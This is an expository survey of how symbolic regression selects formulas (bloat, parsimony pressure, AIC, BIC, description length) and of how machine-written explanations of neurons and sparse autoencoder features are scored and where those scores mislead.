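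Knowledge of physics also shaped the results in more ordinary ways. Schmidt and Lipson acknowledge that the choice of variables affects what the program finds. Given only positions, it found the circle on which the pendulum's end moves. Given velocities as well, it found energy laws, and given accelerations, it found equations of motion. Each search produced a list of about ten formulas, from which the researchers picked the final one by hand. For the double pendulum, accuracy jumped at the formula with 32 nodes, which was the formula for the system's energy. Schmidt and Lipson report that the formula at the jump was an exact law in all their experiments. Physicists already knew the laws of all these systems, so this way of choosing a formula has not been tested on systems with unknown laws, where it would be most useful.

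The choice of sign also matters. With one sign the repaired score favours the energy, the sum of kinetic and potential energy, but with the other it can favour the Lagrangian, their difference, which is not constant during the motion. The supplement contains an apparent example. When the researchers removed cosine from the building blocks, the program's formula for the pendulum was ω² − 19.5999·sin(−1.57079 + θ), which is listed in the supplement as a trigonometric identity for the exact law. But sin(θ − π/2) equals −cos θ, so the printed formula amounts to ω² + 19.6·cos θ. For a pendulum swinging 40 degrees to either side, the energy expression ω² − 19.6·cos θ stays at −15.0, while the printed formula varies between 15.0 and 24.2. The sign may be a misprint, but a score based on absolute values would rate both formulas as perfect.

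### The reply to the objection

*Science*, which had published the original article, rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. W. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming lists an earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2009). The entry also mentions a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. The rebuttal does not appear to be publicly available, so it is unclear whether Schmidt disputed the proof or explained that the program had used a different formula.

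Schmidt and Lipson did not withdraw their claims. In their *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results* (2010), they repeated that the system had worked without prior knowledge of physics. The abstract of Schmidt's doctoral thesis still lists the principle for separating meaningful invariants from trivial ones among its main contributions.

The energy formulas are still correct, since they agree with textbook mechanics, but the dispute undermines the claim that a good score shows a formula is a law. Readers accepted these formulas because they recognised them. With an unfamiliar system, they would have had only the published score, which cannot distinguish a true formula from a false one.

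### Laws that hold only where the data lie

Some of the program's other formulas were good approximations within the range of the recordings but wrong outside it. Schmidt and Lipson first gave it data from a double pendulum moving chaotically at high energy. It returned conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly correct when the arms move so fast that gravity hardly matters. When given data from slow swings, it produced formulas that hold only for small angles and that treat the energies of the two arms as separate. It found the exact energy law only after the researchers combined the two sets of recordings.

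Held-out data from the same recordings would not have exposed these errors. The researchers could tell that the momentum law was inexact because they knew the right answer.

The size of the error can be calculated for the pendulum. With sine and cosine removed, the program returned ω² + 9.7108·θ² − 0.7042·θ⁴, with θ in radians. The last two terms approximate the part of the energy that depends on height, which is exactly 19.6·(1 − cos θ) when measured from the lowest point.

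| Angle from the vertical | Exact value | Value from the program's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | 4.59 | 4.57 |
| 90° | 19.60 | 19.67 |
| 120° | 29.40 | 29.05 |
| 150° | 36.57 | 33.48 |
| 180° | 39.20 | 27.25 |

The formula is within about 1 per cent of the true value up to 120 degrees, but it puts the highest energy at about 150 degrees instead of 180. This implies that a pendulum rising past 150 degrees would speed up instead of slowing down. Someone who had only seen swings of up to 90 degrees would have no reason to suspect this error.

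The program made this error because it lacked suitable building blocks. It returned the best formula it could build, which was an excellent fit, and gave no warning of the problem.

### Noise, and too little data to decide

Noise is especially harmful to a method based on slopes. If each position is uncertain by 0.1 millimetres and the camera takes 100 frames a second, a velocity calculated from two successive frames is uncertain by about 14 millimetres a second. Schmidt and Lipson smoothed their data before calculating slopes, but in simulations of two coupled masses, strong noise could still prevent the method from finding the law. Noise also led to longer formulas for the double pendulum. Formulas almost twice as long as the exact law were slightly more accurate, and they tended to be the exact law plus many small terms that compensated for noise. A reader who did not know the law could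 easily mistake one of these terms for a weak physical effect like friction.

SRBench, a benchmark that La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, tested the effect of noise more systematically. It compared 14 symbolic regression methods on a large collection of problems, some of them generated from known formulas with different amounts of added noise. Several methods performed about equally well at recovering the exact formula from noisy data, and none stood out.

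Better search cannot always help, because the data may not contain enough information to identify the formula. For example, one candidate law might make the force on a pendulum proportional to θ and another might make it proportional to sin θ, with the same constant. At 10 degrees, θ is 0.1745 and sin θ is 0.1736. If each measurement has a random error of 0.01, it takes about 500 readings at that angle for the difference to reach twice the uncertainty of their average. At 40 degrees the difference is 0.055, and a single reading is usually enough. Schmidt and Lipson's program similarly needed swings of roughly 40 degrees to either side before it found the full trigonometric terms. The two laws are even harder to tell apart if the search can also adjust the constant.

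In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2023), Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues studied when a formula can be recovered from a finite set of noisy data that it generated. They found that the true formula can be learned when there is little noise, but that above a certain level of noise, no method can identify it from the data alone. In both cases, choosing formulas by their probability given the data led to the best possible predictions on new data. A researcher who checks only the predictions will therefore not notice when the true formula cannot be identified, because the predictions can still be accurate.

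### Different formulas from repeated runs

Cosmologists who built fast emulators found that two runs of symbolic regression on the same data can produce different formulas. Schmidt and Lipson also got inconsistent results with their last direct method, which once found the correct equation of a circle but could not do so reliably. With the slope-based score, all 20 runs found the correct equation.

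Comparing runs is an easy check, but two formulas that look different may be the same function, as cos θ and sin(θ + π/2) are. If they do differ, at most one is exactly right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every run shares the same data, building blocks and score. All the runs that minimised distance from zero could agree on x − x, and all the runs on slow swings could agree on a small-angle law.

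Even a single run can leave many candidate formulas. *AI Descartes* (2021) notes that many formulas balance accuracy against length for any given dataset, and that identifying the scientifically meaningful ones is a major challenge. Its system tests candidates against background theory as well as data. Another common approach, covered in the next section, is to prefer the formula with the shortest description length.

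### How often programs recover the right formula

Symbolic regression can recover a very high share of textbook formulas from clean data. Eureqa, a commercial program based on Schmidt and Lipson's algorithm, recovered 71 of 100 textbook equations from exact data, according to *SynPAT* (2025), a system that generates artificial physical theories for testing. A later program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100, though the comparison mixed training problems with test problems.

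A perfect score on such a set is limited evidence that a program can discover new laws, because the data contained no noise and the answers were known physics equations, which tend to be short and to use familiar operations. A program designed with those equations in mind will do well on them but may do much worse on a system with an unfamiliar law. In a 2025 update of SRBench, which covered nearly twice as many methods as the original, no single algorithm was best on all the datasets.

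### Equations that a language model may remember

Language models add another difficulty because they have been trained on textbooks that contain the known laws. If the variables in a problem are labelled as two masses, a distance and a force, a model can produce the law of gravitation without using the measurements. The formula will be correct and fit perfectly, but it is not evidence that the model can find a law from data.

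Shojaee and colleagues designed LLM-SRBench in 2025 to separate the ability to discover an equation from the ability to recall it. Its 239 problems come from four scientific fields and fall into two groups. The first group rewrites well-known physical formulas in unfamiliar forms, for example by asking for a variable that is normally an input. The law of gravitation would become a formula for distance, r = √(G·m₁m₂/F), and a model that had memorised the usual version would still have to work out the new one. The second group adds invented terms to known scientific models, so that the complete equation should not appear in any textbook.

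The best system in the original study found the correct form of the equation in 31.5 per cent of cases. It combined a language model with a search that proposes equations, fits their constants to the data and bases new proposals on the better ones. The study used fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so the figure is a baseline from early 2025, not an estimate of what late-2026 models can do.

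The problems with invented terms are a harder test than the rewritten formulas because they exclude recall better. A capable model can remember the usual law of gravitation and rearrange it in one line of algebra without using the data, so a high score on the rewritten formulas becomes weaker evidence of discovery as models improve at algebra. When a law contains an invented term, the model can remember only part of the answer and has to work out the rest from the measurements. These problems stop excluding recall once the benchmark's answers enter the training data of later models. Recall is also a risk when an AI agent investigates a network and researchers have already published descriptions of its circuits.

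## Why do generated formulas grow, and does preferring short ones keep out false ones?

When Schmidt and Lipson gave their program noisy data from the double pendulum, it returned formulas almost twice as long as the exact law. The extra terms fitted the noise. Genetic programming also produces extra terms that contribute nothing. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the average formula in a population would stay roughly the same size for some generations and then grow quickly, usually without a matching gain in accuracy. Growth without that gain is called *bloat*. Some growth is necessary when a run starts from small random trees, because it has to build larger ones before it can fit complicated data.

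### Why selection lengthens formulas

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, evolved programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection for fitness and found that this selection caused the programs to grow.

Their explanation is a counting argument. Once a run has found a good solution, most new candidates that do equally well are rewritings of it, and a solution can usually be written in many more long ways than short ones. If the only building blocks are x, + and −, one tree with a single node computes x. Four trees with five nodes also compute x, including x + (x − x) and (x + x) − x, as do 84 trees with nine nodes and 2,640 with thirteen. All of these trees have the same error on any data, so a search guided only by error will drift towards the long ones.

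Another explanation is that inert code protects a formula from damage. Take x·x + 0·B, where B is any branch of 15 nodes. The whole tree has 21 nodes, and changing any of the 15 in B leaves the output the same. A random crossover or mutation is therefore harmless at least 71 per cent of the time, whereas almost any change to plain x·x alters its output. As a result, the longer formula's children are more likely to be as fit as their parent.

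Two other explanations involve crossover. The first is that inert branches tend to be small and near the leaves, so replacing one with a branch of average size lengthens a formula without harming it. The second is that crossover creates many formulas too small to fit the data, and selection removes them, leaving formulas that are larger than average. By 2008 all these explanations had supporters, and specialists had not agreed on a single theory.

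### Long and correct, short and false

Bloat and overfitting are different faults. The generating formula in the demonstration run, x² + 2.54·cos(z) − 0.5, has ten nodes. Adding (z − z) to it three times bloats it to 22 nodes, but it remains exactly right on all data. The formula x·x − 0.28 has only five nodes but is false.

A short formula can fit even pure noise. The formula sin(ωx) has four nodes and one adjustable constant. Suppose coin tosses assign a plus or a minus to each of the points x = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Setting ω = 101π gives the sine the signs plus, minus, plus at those points, and ω = 1,011π gives minus, plus, minus. Each of the eight possible patterns has a value of ω that fits it, and the same is true for any number of points in the series 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

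In *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010) noted that removing bloat does not necessarily remove overfitting, or vice versa. They saw an apparent conflict with the principle that the best model is the one that needs the least information to state, and proposed measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity separately. Other studies of genetic programming have found little correlation between a formula's size and its accuracy on new data. Part of the conflict disappears if a formula's size is a poor measure of the information needed to state it. For example, sin(ωx) looks short only because the node count treats ω as one symbol, however many digits it has.

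### Three ways to apply parsimony pressure

The crudest way to control length is to set a maximum size. Some programs enforce the limit by replacing each oversized child formula with a copy of its parent. Parents close to the limit produce the most oversized children, so they are copied most often, and the population fills up with formulas just under the limit.

The classic form of *parsimony pressure* subtracts a fixed amount c from a formula's fitness for every node. If the program uses errors instead of fitness, it minimises the error plus c times the number of nodes. The effect depends heavily on c. Six formulas illustrate this: the four listed earlier for the demonstration run, the generating formula, and the generating formula without its −0.5. This last version has eight nodes and a mean squared error of 0.25. The winner changes with c as follows.

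| Penalty per node | Winning formula | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | x·x + 2.54·cos(z) − 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.125 to 0.56 | x·x + 2.54·cos(z) | 8 |
| 0.56 to 0.69 | x·x + cos(z) | 6 |
| 0.69 to 19.5 | x·x | 3 |
| Above 19.5 | 4.43 | 1 |

The true formula scores best only if the penalty is small, and with noisy data a penalty that small might let even longer formulas score better. The right penalty also depends on the units. If y is a length, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every squared error by 10,000 but doesn't change the node counts.

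Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, recalculate the penalty in every generation. If formulas leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, the average length rises whenever length and fitness have a positive covariance, meaning that longer formulas tend to be fitter. Subtracting c per node reduces that covariance by c times the variance of length. It reaches zero when

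c = Cov(length, fitness) / Var(length).

Suppose a population contains formulas with 5, 10, 15 and 20 nodes, whose fitnesses are 2, 3, 5 and 6. The formulas average 12.5 nodes, but parents chosen in proportion to fitness average 14.7, so the formulas will get longer. Dividing the covariance of length and fitness, 8.75, by the variance of length, 31.25, gives c = 0.28. Subtracting c times each formula's length from its fitness leaves fitnesses of 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the parents then average exactly 12.5 nodes. The method controls size well, but the user still has to know what size suits the data.

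A two-objective search treats error and length as separate objectives, so it needs no penalty weight for length. It puts the formulas on the Pareto front in a first group, then repeats the sorting on the rest to form later groups. To choose a parent, it draws a few formulas at random and takes the one from the earliest group. A formula with inert code ranks below the same formula without it, but only if the search has found the shorter version. One formula must still be chosen from the final front.

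### What a formula costs to state

Several criteria make that choice automatically, and lower values are better in all of them. They start from the likelihood L, the probability of the data according to the formula with its best-fitting constants. If the errors follow a normal distribution of unknown width, −2 log L equals N times the logarithm of the mean squared error, plus a term that is the same for every formula. Here N is the number of data points, and all logarithms are natural. The two classic criteria add a charge for each of the p fitted constants:

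AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log N

According to *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is used to judge how well a model predicts new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is used to judge which model is most plausible, assuming the true one is among the candidates.

With 100 data points, the penalty for each constant is 2 under AIC and 4.6 under BIC. In the demonstration run, going from x·x to x·x − 0.28 lowers the error from 3.44 to 3.36. If we treat the remaining misfit as noise, −2 log L falls by 100·log(3.44/3.36), or about 2.4. AIC therefore selects the formula with the spurious constant, while BIC selects x·x.

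Both criteria penalize only fitted constants. Changing x·x to x·x + cos(z) adds three nodes but no constant, so the penalty stays the same. A search can try thousands of such additions and keep whichever happens to lower the error.

*Description length* charges for the symbols as well. It is the length of a message that first states the formula and then states the data with the formula's help. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, use this version:

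DL = −log L + k log n + Σ log cⱼ + Σ (½ log Iᵢ + log |θᵢ| − ½ log 3)

The first term is the length of the part of the message that encodes the data. In the second, k is the number of nodes and n is the number of distinct symbols. The third is the length needed to encode fixed whole numbers cⱼ, such as the 2 in v²/2, and the last is the length needed to encode the fitted constants θᵢ. The Fisher information Iᵢ measures how quickly the fit worsens when θᵢ moves away from its best value. If the fit worsens quickly, the constant needs more digits. The ½ log 3 comes from the rule for rounding the constants.

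Kronberger and colleagues leave constants out of k and n, because the other terms already cover them. The formula for kinetic energy, m·v·v/2, then has six symbols (m, v, v, two multiplications and a division), of which four are distinct. Its structural cost is

6 log 4 + log 2 = 8.32 + 0.69 ≈ 9.0 nats.

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and 9.0 nats equal 13 bits.

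Search-induced overfitting gets worse as the set of candidate formulas grows, because larger sets contain better lucky fits. The structural cost also rises with the size of the set. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 strings of six symbols drawn from four, and the factor of 2 for the constant makes 8,192, which has a natural logarithm of 9.0. A formula with a structural cost of 9 nats therefore has to make the data about 8,000 times more probable to beat a formula with no structural cost.

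Preferring short formulas protects against false ones only if the user fixes the code for measuring length before seeing the data. Otherwise, anyone can make a favourite formula short by giving it its own symbol. The preference also protects only against formulas that fit by luck. The small-angle law of the pendulum is short and fits small swings very well for a reason unrelated to luck, so no penalty for length will remove it.

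Scoring by description length does rule out sin(ωx). Each further point in the series adds a digit to ω, which takes log 10 = 2.3 nats in an ordinary decimal code, while listing the sign of that point directly would take log 2 = 0.7 nats. The message is longer with the formula than without it, so the formula compresses nothing. AIC would add a penalty of 2 for ω regardless of how many digits it has.

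### Which criterion selects better formulas?

Kronberger and colleagues ran two-objective genetic programming 100 times on each of 34 problem settings. They used each criterion to select one formula from each resulting Pareto front, then compared the selected formulas on test data. A statistical model that rates the criteria like teams in a league gives description length an 88.8 per cent probability of beating AIC and a 73.0 per cent probability of beating BIC. Against BIC with an added structural penalty for symbols, the probability is 51.8 per cent, which they class as a tie. The two tied criteria differ only in how they penalise fitted constants, so most of the advantage over plain BIC appears to come from penalising symbols.

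The gap was widest with little data. The following figures are median R² values on noise-free test data for a synthetic problem in which five of ten variables matter. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than always predicting the average.

| Training points | AIC | BIC | BIC plus structural cost | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.829 | −1.633 | 0.825 | 0.796 |
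| 100 | 0.520 | 0.721 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

AIC did best on one industrial dataset, a time series of measurements from a distillation tower. Whoever prepared the data had shuffled the series before splitting it into training and test sets. Kronberger and colleagues suspect that this broke the assumption of independent errors, and they could not induce overfitting on that dataset.

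Description length also works better for choosing the final formula than for guiding the search. When it was the only measure of fitness, the population of formulas quickly lost variety and settled on ones that were too simple. On one synthetic problem the median R² was 0.742, compared with 0.995 when the search balanced error against length and used description length only to choose the final formula. Across all settings, the second procedure beats the first with probability 76 per cent. A search usually reaches a complicated formula through long formulas that are not yet accurate, and a strict penalty on length removes them.

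Kronberger and colleagues also tried a search that balanced error against the length of the formula's full description instead of its node count. It usually found formulas with a lower description length, but their test errors were no better. On another problem, the formula that generated the data had 23 nodes. Description length was lowest at about 23 nodes, but formulas with about 30 nodes predicted best, so choosing by prediction would have favoured a formula longer than the true one.

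Two other comparisons from 2026, both co-authored by Kronberger, are less favourable. Soltani and colleagues took seven known functions and generated 100 noisy data points from each. They altered each function at random until they had 100 wrong versions that fitted those points better than the true one did. When the candidates were ranked by each criterion, the true formula came on average 5th by description length, 6th by BIC, 9th by AIC and 62nd by training error alone. It did not come first by any criterion for any of the seven functions. Selecting by description length gave the lowest or nearly the lowest test error on six of them, but on the seventh it favoured formulas too simple to capture the function's shape.

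In *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming*, Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) found no criterion that was reliable on all 20 of the real datasets they used. Criteria that stressed accuracy often overfitted, while those that stressed simplicity could underfit. Soltani and colleagues suggest that the usual assumptions about noise may not suit real data, or that the difference comes from how each study produced its candidate formulas. The first explanation is more worrying for anyone studying an unfamiliar system, because they will not know what kind of noise to assume.

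*Beyond Accuracy and Complexity* finds that many short formulas found by symbolic regression magnify tiny rounding errors, though real physical equations usually do not. Measuring a formula's error and length does not reveal this fault. For example, (1 − cos x)/x² is about 0.5 at x = 0.0001, but a calculator that keeps seven digits rounds the cosine to 1 and returns 0.

### When the explanation is a sentence

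A description of a feature can be short because it is vague, like the single word "nouns". Counting only words would favour it, but description length also includes the information needed to correct its errors. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 excerpts, and we must specify which ones. "Nouns" applies to half the excerpts, including all the active ones. A more specific description of eleven words applies to 120 excerpts, 90 of them active. If choosing each word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 10.8 nats, the totals are as follows.

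| Description | Cost of the words | Cost of listing the active excerpts | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 560 | 560 |
| "Nouns" | 11 | 490 | 501 |
| Specific, eleven words | 119 | 146 | 265 |

The longer description wins easily. Current pipelines tend to use a cruder method, a size limit. The explainer is limited to 20 words in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and to one sentence and 120 tokens in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. These limits keep labels readable, but they don't favor a precise phrase over a broad label like "nouns".

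Some pipelines therefore judge vagueness separately. When Meng and colleagues filtered features for SAEVerbalizer, they told a language model to be conservative about explanations such as "things" or "important words", and to give a low mark to any list that combined different meanings, even if every example matched something on the list. Penalizing such lists makes sense when the aim is to find features with one meaning, but it would be harmful as a general rule. A polysemantic neuron that responds to blue objects, legal terms and closing brackets has to be described with a list, because any shorter description is vague or incomplete.

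Descriptions in words can also contain the equivalent of inert code. If an explainer adds "or names of Byzantine officials" to a correct description and no test excerpt mentions one, the score stays the same. An agent that revises its descriptions and keeps every change that doesn't lower the score could collect many such clauses. Unlike a term that always equals zero, an untested clause is a claim about the network that may be false.

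The length of an explanation also depends on the language. If physicists had a building block K for kinetic energy, its formula would take one symbol instead of six symbols and a constant. Symbolic regression handles this by fixing a small set of blocks before the run. The English vocabulary also existed before anyone looked at the network, so penalizing long descriptions can still offer some protection against ones that fit by chance. But English has short words for things people often talk about, so preferring short descriptions partly means preferring familiar concepts. "Sarcasm" is one word, although a network may need many components to detect it. "The token just after an opening bracket" takes seven words but is easy to compute with a simple attention head.

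An explanation's score also depends on the simulator that reads it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that an explainer could use a code that people cannot interpret, or a concept it misunderstands, and still score highly if the simulator shares the code or the misunderstanding. The paper also suggests a different way to measure length, by counting concepts. It writes an explanation as a weighted sum of concepts, so that a neuron's activation might be 0.9 times "blue" plus 0.4 times "sea", and an ordinary one-label description has length 1. The number of concepts plays much the same role as the number of fitted constants in a formula, and rewording a label doesn't change it.

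### Describing activations briefly

Description length can also apply to the features themselves. The usual training objective for a sparse autoencoder penalises errors and active features, but not the size of the dictionary. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every activation pattern in the training data can reconstruct each pattern perfectly with a single feature, but it has memorised the data.

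Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a way of sending activations in a compressed message. The message has to specify which features are active, which takes more nats when there are more features to choose from. Naming one feature takes 6.9 nats in a dictionary of 1,000 and 9.2 in a dictionary of 10,000. If a wider dictionary splits every feature into ten narrower ones, the number of active features may stay the same, but naming each one takes 2.3 more nats. Under description length, the split is worthwhile only if the narrower features save at least that much elsewhere, for instance through better reconstruction.

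They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best autoencoders by description length had features that represented substantial line segments. Autoencoders whose features were memorised whole digits or tiny fragments did worse. This result is sensible for digits, where people can see what a good part looks like, but images of digits are far simpler than a language model's activations.

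The later paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says the approach improves on sparsity in three ways: it avoids unwanted splitting, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's width, and makes the explanation unique. It leaves open how to ensure that the features are causally relevant to what the model does. A concise code for activations may still include details that later layers don't use. Small size doesn't guarantee that a circuit is correct either, since two minimal circuits for the same behaviour can conflict.

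### How length affects a description's score

Researchers sometimes describe a unit in an image network with a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which a beam search builds up to a fixed maximum length. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) removes the maximum and continues the search until the score stops improving. Explanations then vary in length from unit to unit, which the paper's authors consider better than giving them all the same length. But the search accepts any improvement, however small. If it computes the score on the same images throughout, a clause that raises the score by luck will lengthen the explanation, much as an extra constant lengthens a formula when training error is the only criterion.

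Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for language models as part of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a larger study of how pipeline choices affect scores. One of their two explainers, GPT-4o-mini, tended to write longer descriptions than the other, Gemini Flash, so they repeated the comparison with both limited to ten words. For features of Apertus-8B, the larger subject model, the limit lowered the average simulation score with both explainers. According to the paper's text, detection scores also dropped, but according to the figure caption, the effect on detection was minimal. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, the limit made little difference to any score. So extra words sometimes carry information that a simulator can use, and a tight limit can remove it.

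Fuzzing scores hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that length doesn't matter. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia and found that a rule that counted the highlighted tokens, without reading the description, could outscore the language-model judges. If a test is that easy to pass without the description, its results may not depend much on how detailed the description is.

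Simulation scores have the opposite problem, because they vary widely for reasons unrelated to the wording. For one feature of Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues drew five random sets of examples from the same collection of texts and had the explainer write a description for each. Three of the five descriptions were identical ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions"), but their simulation scores were 0.729, 0.251 and −0.008. Because identical descriptions can score so differently, a researcher can learn almost nothing about the effect of length by comparing a short description with a long one on a single feature.

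## Do the usual scores tell correct descriptions of neurons and features from wrong ones?

Most people who use a machine-written description of a feature rely on its score instead of testing it themselves. The score usually comes from one of four tests. Simulation, detection and fuzzing measure how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Intervention tests measure how well it predicts how the model's output changes when someone changes the feature's activation. A wrong description can do well on any of these tests, and each test misses different mistakes.

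### Four scores for one feature

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on the word "Saturday", 4 on "Sunday" and 0 on every other word. An explainer might describe it too narrowly as "Saturday", too broadly as "days of the week", or correctly as "Saturday or Sunday".

A *simulation* score is the correlation between the actual activations and those a language model predicts from the description. In this example, the simulator predicts 10 for any word that fits the description and 0 for the rest. Researchers usually choose the test texts by "top-and-random" sampling, which mixes the excerpts with the strongest activations and randomly picked ones. Here the five strongest would all contain "Saturday", and five random ones would probably contain no day. On these ten excerpts the three descriptions give identical predictions, so all three get a perfect score of 1.

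A wider test of 20 ten-word excerpts distinguishes the descriptions. Five excerpts contain "Saturday", five contain "Sunday", five contain a weekday such as "Tuesday", and five contain no day of the week.

| Description | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saturday" | 0.93 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| "Saturday or Sunday" | 0.92 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| "Days of the week" | 0.74 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

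The narrow description scores slightly higher than the correct one in simulation. On "Sunday", where the true activation is 4, the simulator predicts 0 from the narrow description and 10 from the correct one, which is further off. Correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations, so ignoring the weak ones lowers a description's score only slightly.

In *detection*, the judge uses a description to pick out the active excerpts. It gets the five Sunday excerpts wrong with "Saturday" and the five weekday excerpts wrong with "days of the week". Detection doesn't check which word the feature responds to. If the feature responded to the word after "Saturday" instead, the judge would pick the same excerpts and the score would not change.

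For *fuzzing*, the judge checks the highlighting in two copies of each of the ten active excerpts, one with the active word highlighted and one with another word highlighted. "Days of the week" passes every time because the wrong highlight never falls on the name of a day. Paulo and colleagues point out that a description can also do well on fuzzing if it names the right words but leaves out the context those words need. They recommend using more than one score.

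Their *intervention* score compares two texts by the subject model, one written normally and one written while the researchers change the feature's activation. A language model estimates how probable the description is after reading each text. If the probability is 0.02 after the normal text and 0.10 after the altered one, the score is log(0.10/0.02), or 1.6 nats. A very strong intervention can force the subject model to produce the same words whatever the prompt, and such output is trivial to describe. Scores can therefore be compared fairly only between interventions that shift the subject model's output probabilities by the same amount.

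An intervention score does not test what activates the feature. If the "Saturday" feature mainly makes the model write "night" next, a correct description of its inputs could score badly. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple theme. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance.

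Researchers prefer detection and fuzzing in large part because they cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that using Llama 70b to score 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper of two forms of simulation.

### Descriptions written from the strongest activations

An explainer that reads only the strongest excerpts for the "Saturday" feature will never see "Sunday". This kind of sampling error causes many wrong labels, and researchers knew about it before language models began writing the descriptions.

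Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an earlier language model from Google in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran it on sentences from four sources and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. In those from a collection of novels, characters were taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have had a clear and confident account of the neuron.

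Two annotators then read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons but in only 14 per cent of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Random directions in the model's activations looked as meaningful as neurons, with a pattern in 82 per cent of cases.

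Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how the model arranges sentences in its activation space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences that most strongly activate almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common, whether or not the direction represents it. New Quora questions would probably have confirmed the "songs" label for neuron 221, since they fall in the same region. The study sampled only 25 neurons, and its annotators differed considerably in how readily they found patterns.

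SAE features show the same tendency. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive excerpts than descriptions written from the whole range of activations, but missed so many weaker examples that their detection and fuzzing scores were lower on average. Paulo and colleagues could see this only because they took test excerpts from each tenth of the activation range, not just from the strongest activations.

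Even the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly may have no single theme. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models split descriptions of such excerpts into separate conditions and group the similar ones. They counted between two and three meanings per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and about five in Llama-3.1-8B. The counts depend on how finely the program groups the conditions, so the difference between models may not mean much. But if a neuron has several meanings, a description with only one theme will be incomplete.

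### How GPT-4's best-scoring descriptions failed

The first large test of machine-written descriptions examined those OpenAI published in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

They looked for words that a description wrongly included and words that it wrongly left out. For the first, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. For the second, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. A manual check found that over 95 per cent of the test sentences were valid.

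On average, the neurons were active on 64 per cent of the words their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered 50 per cent of the words on which the neurons were active (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

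The simulation score had missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.5 per cent.

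Two features of the design make the result look somewhat worse than it is. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, whereas OpenAI had said only that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI's descriptions could also be read in different ways. More than 30 per cent contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

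In the second part of the study, the researchers tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's output. For example, a model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The method replaces a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001. The researchers ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, using tasks such as changing a verb's tense or naming a country's capital.

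Replacing the neurons whose labels scored best for a concept had about as much effect as replacing the same number of random neurons, except for numbers, where the labelled neurons had more effect. Replacing neurons chosen directly for their correlation with the relevant words had far more effect in every task, which shows that better neurons existed. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour, so even a perfect description of one neuron would have failed a causal test of that neuron alone.

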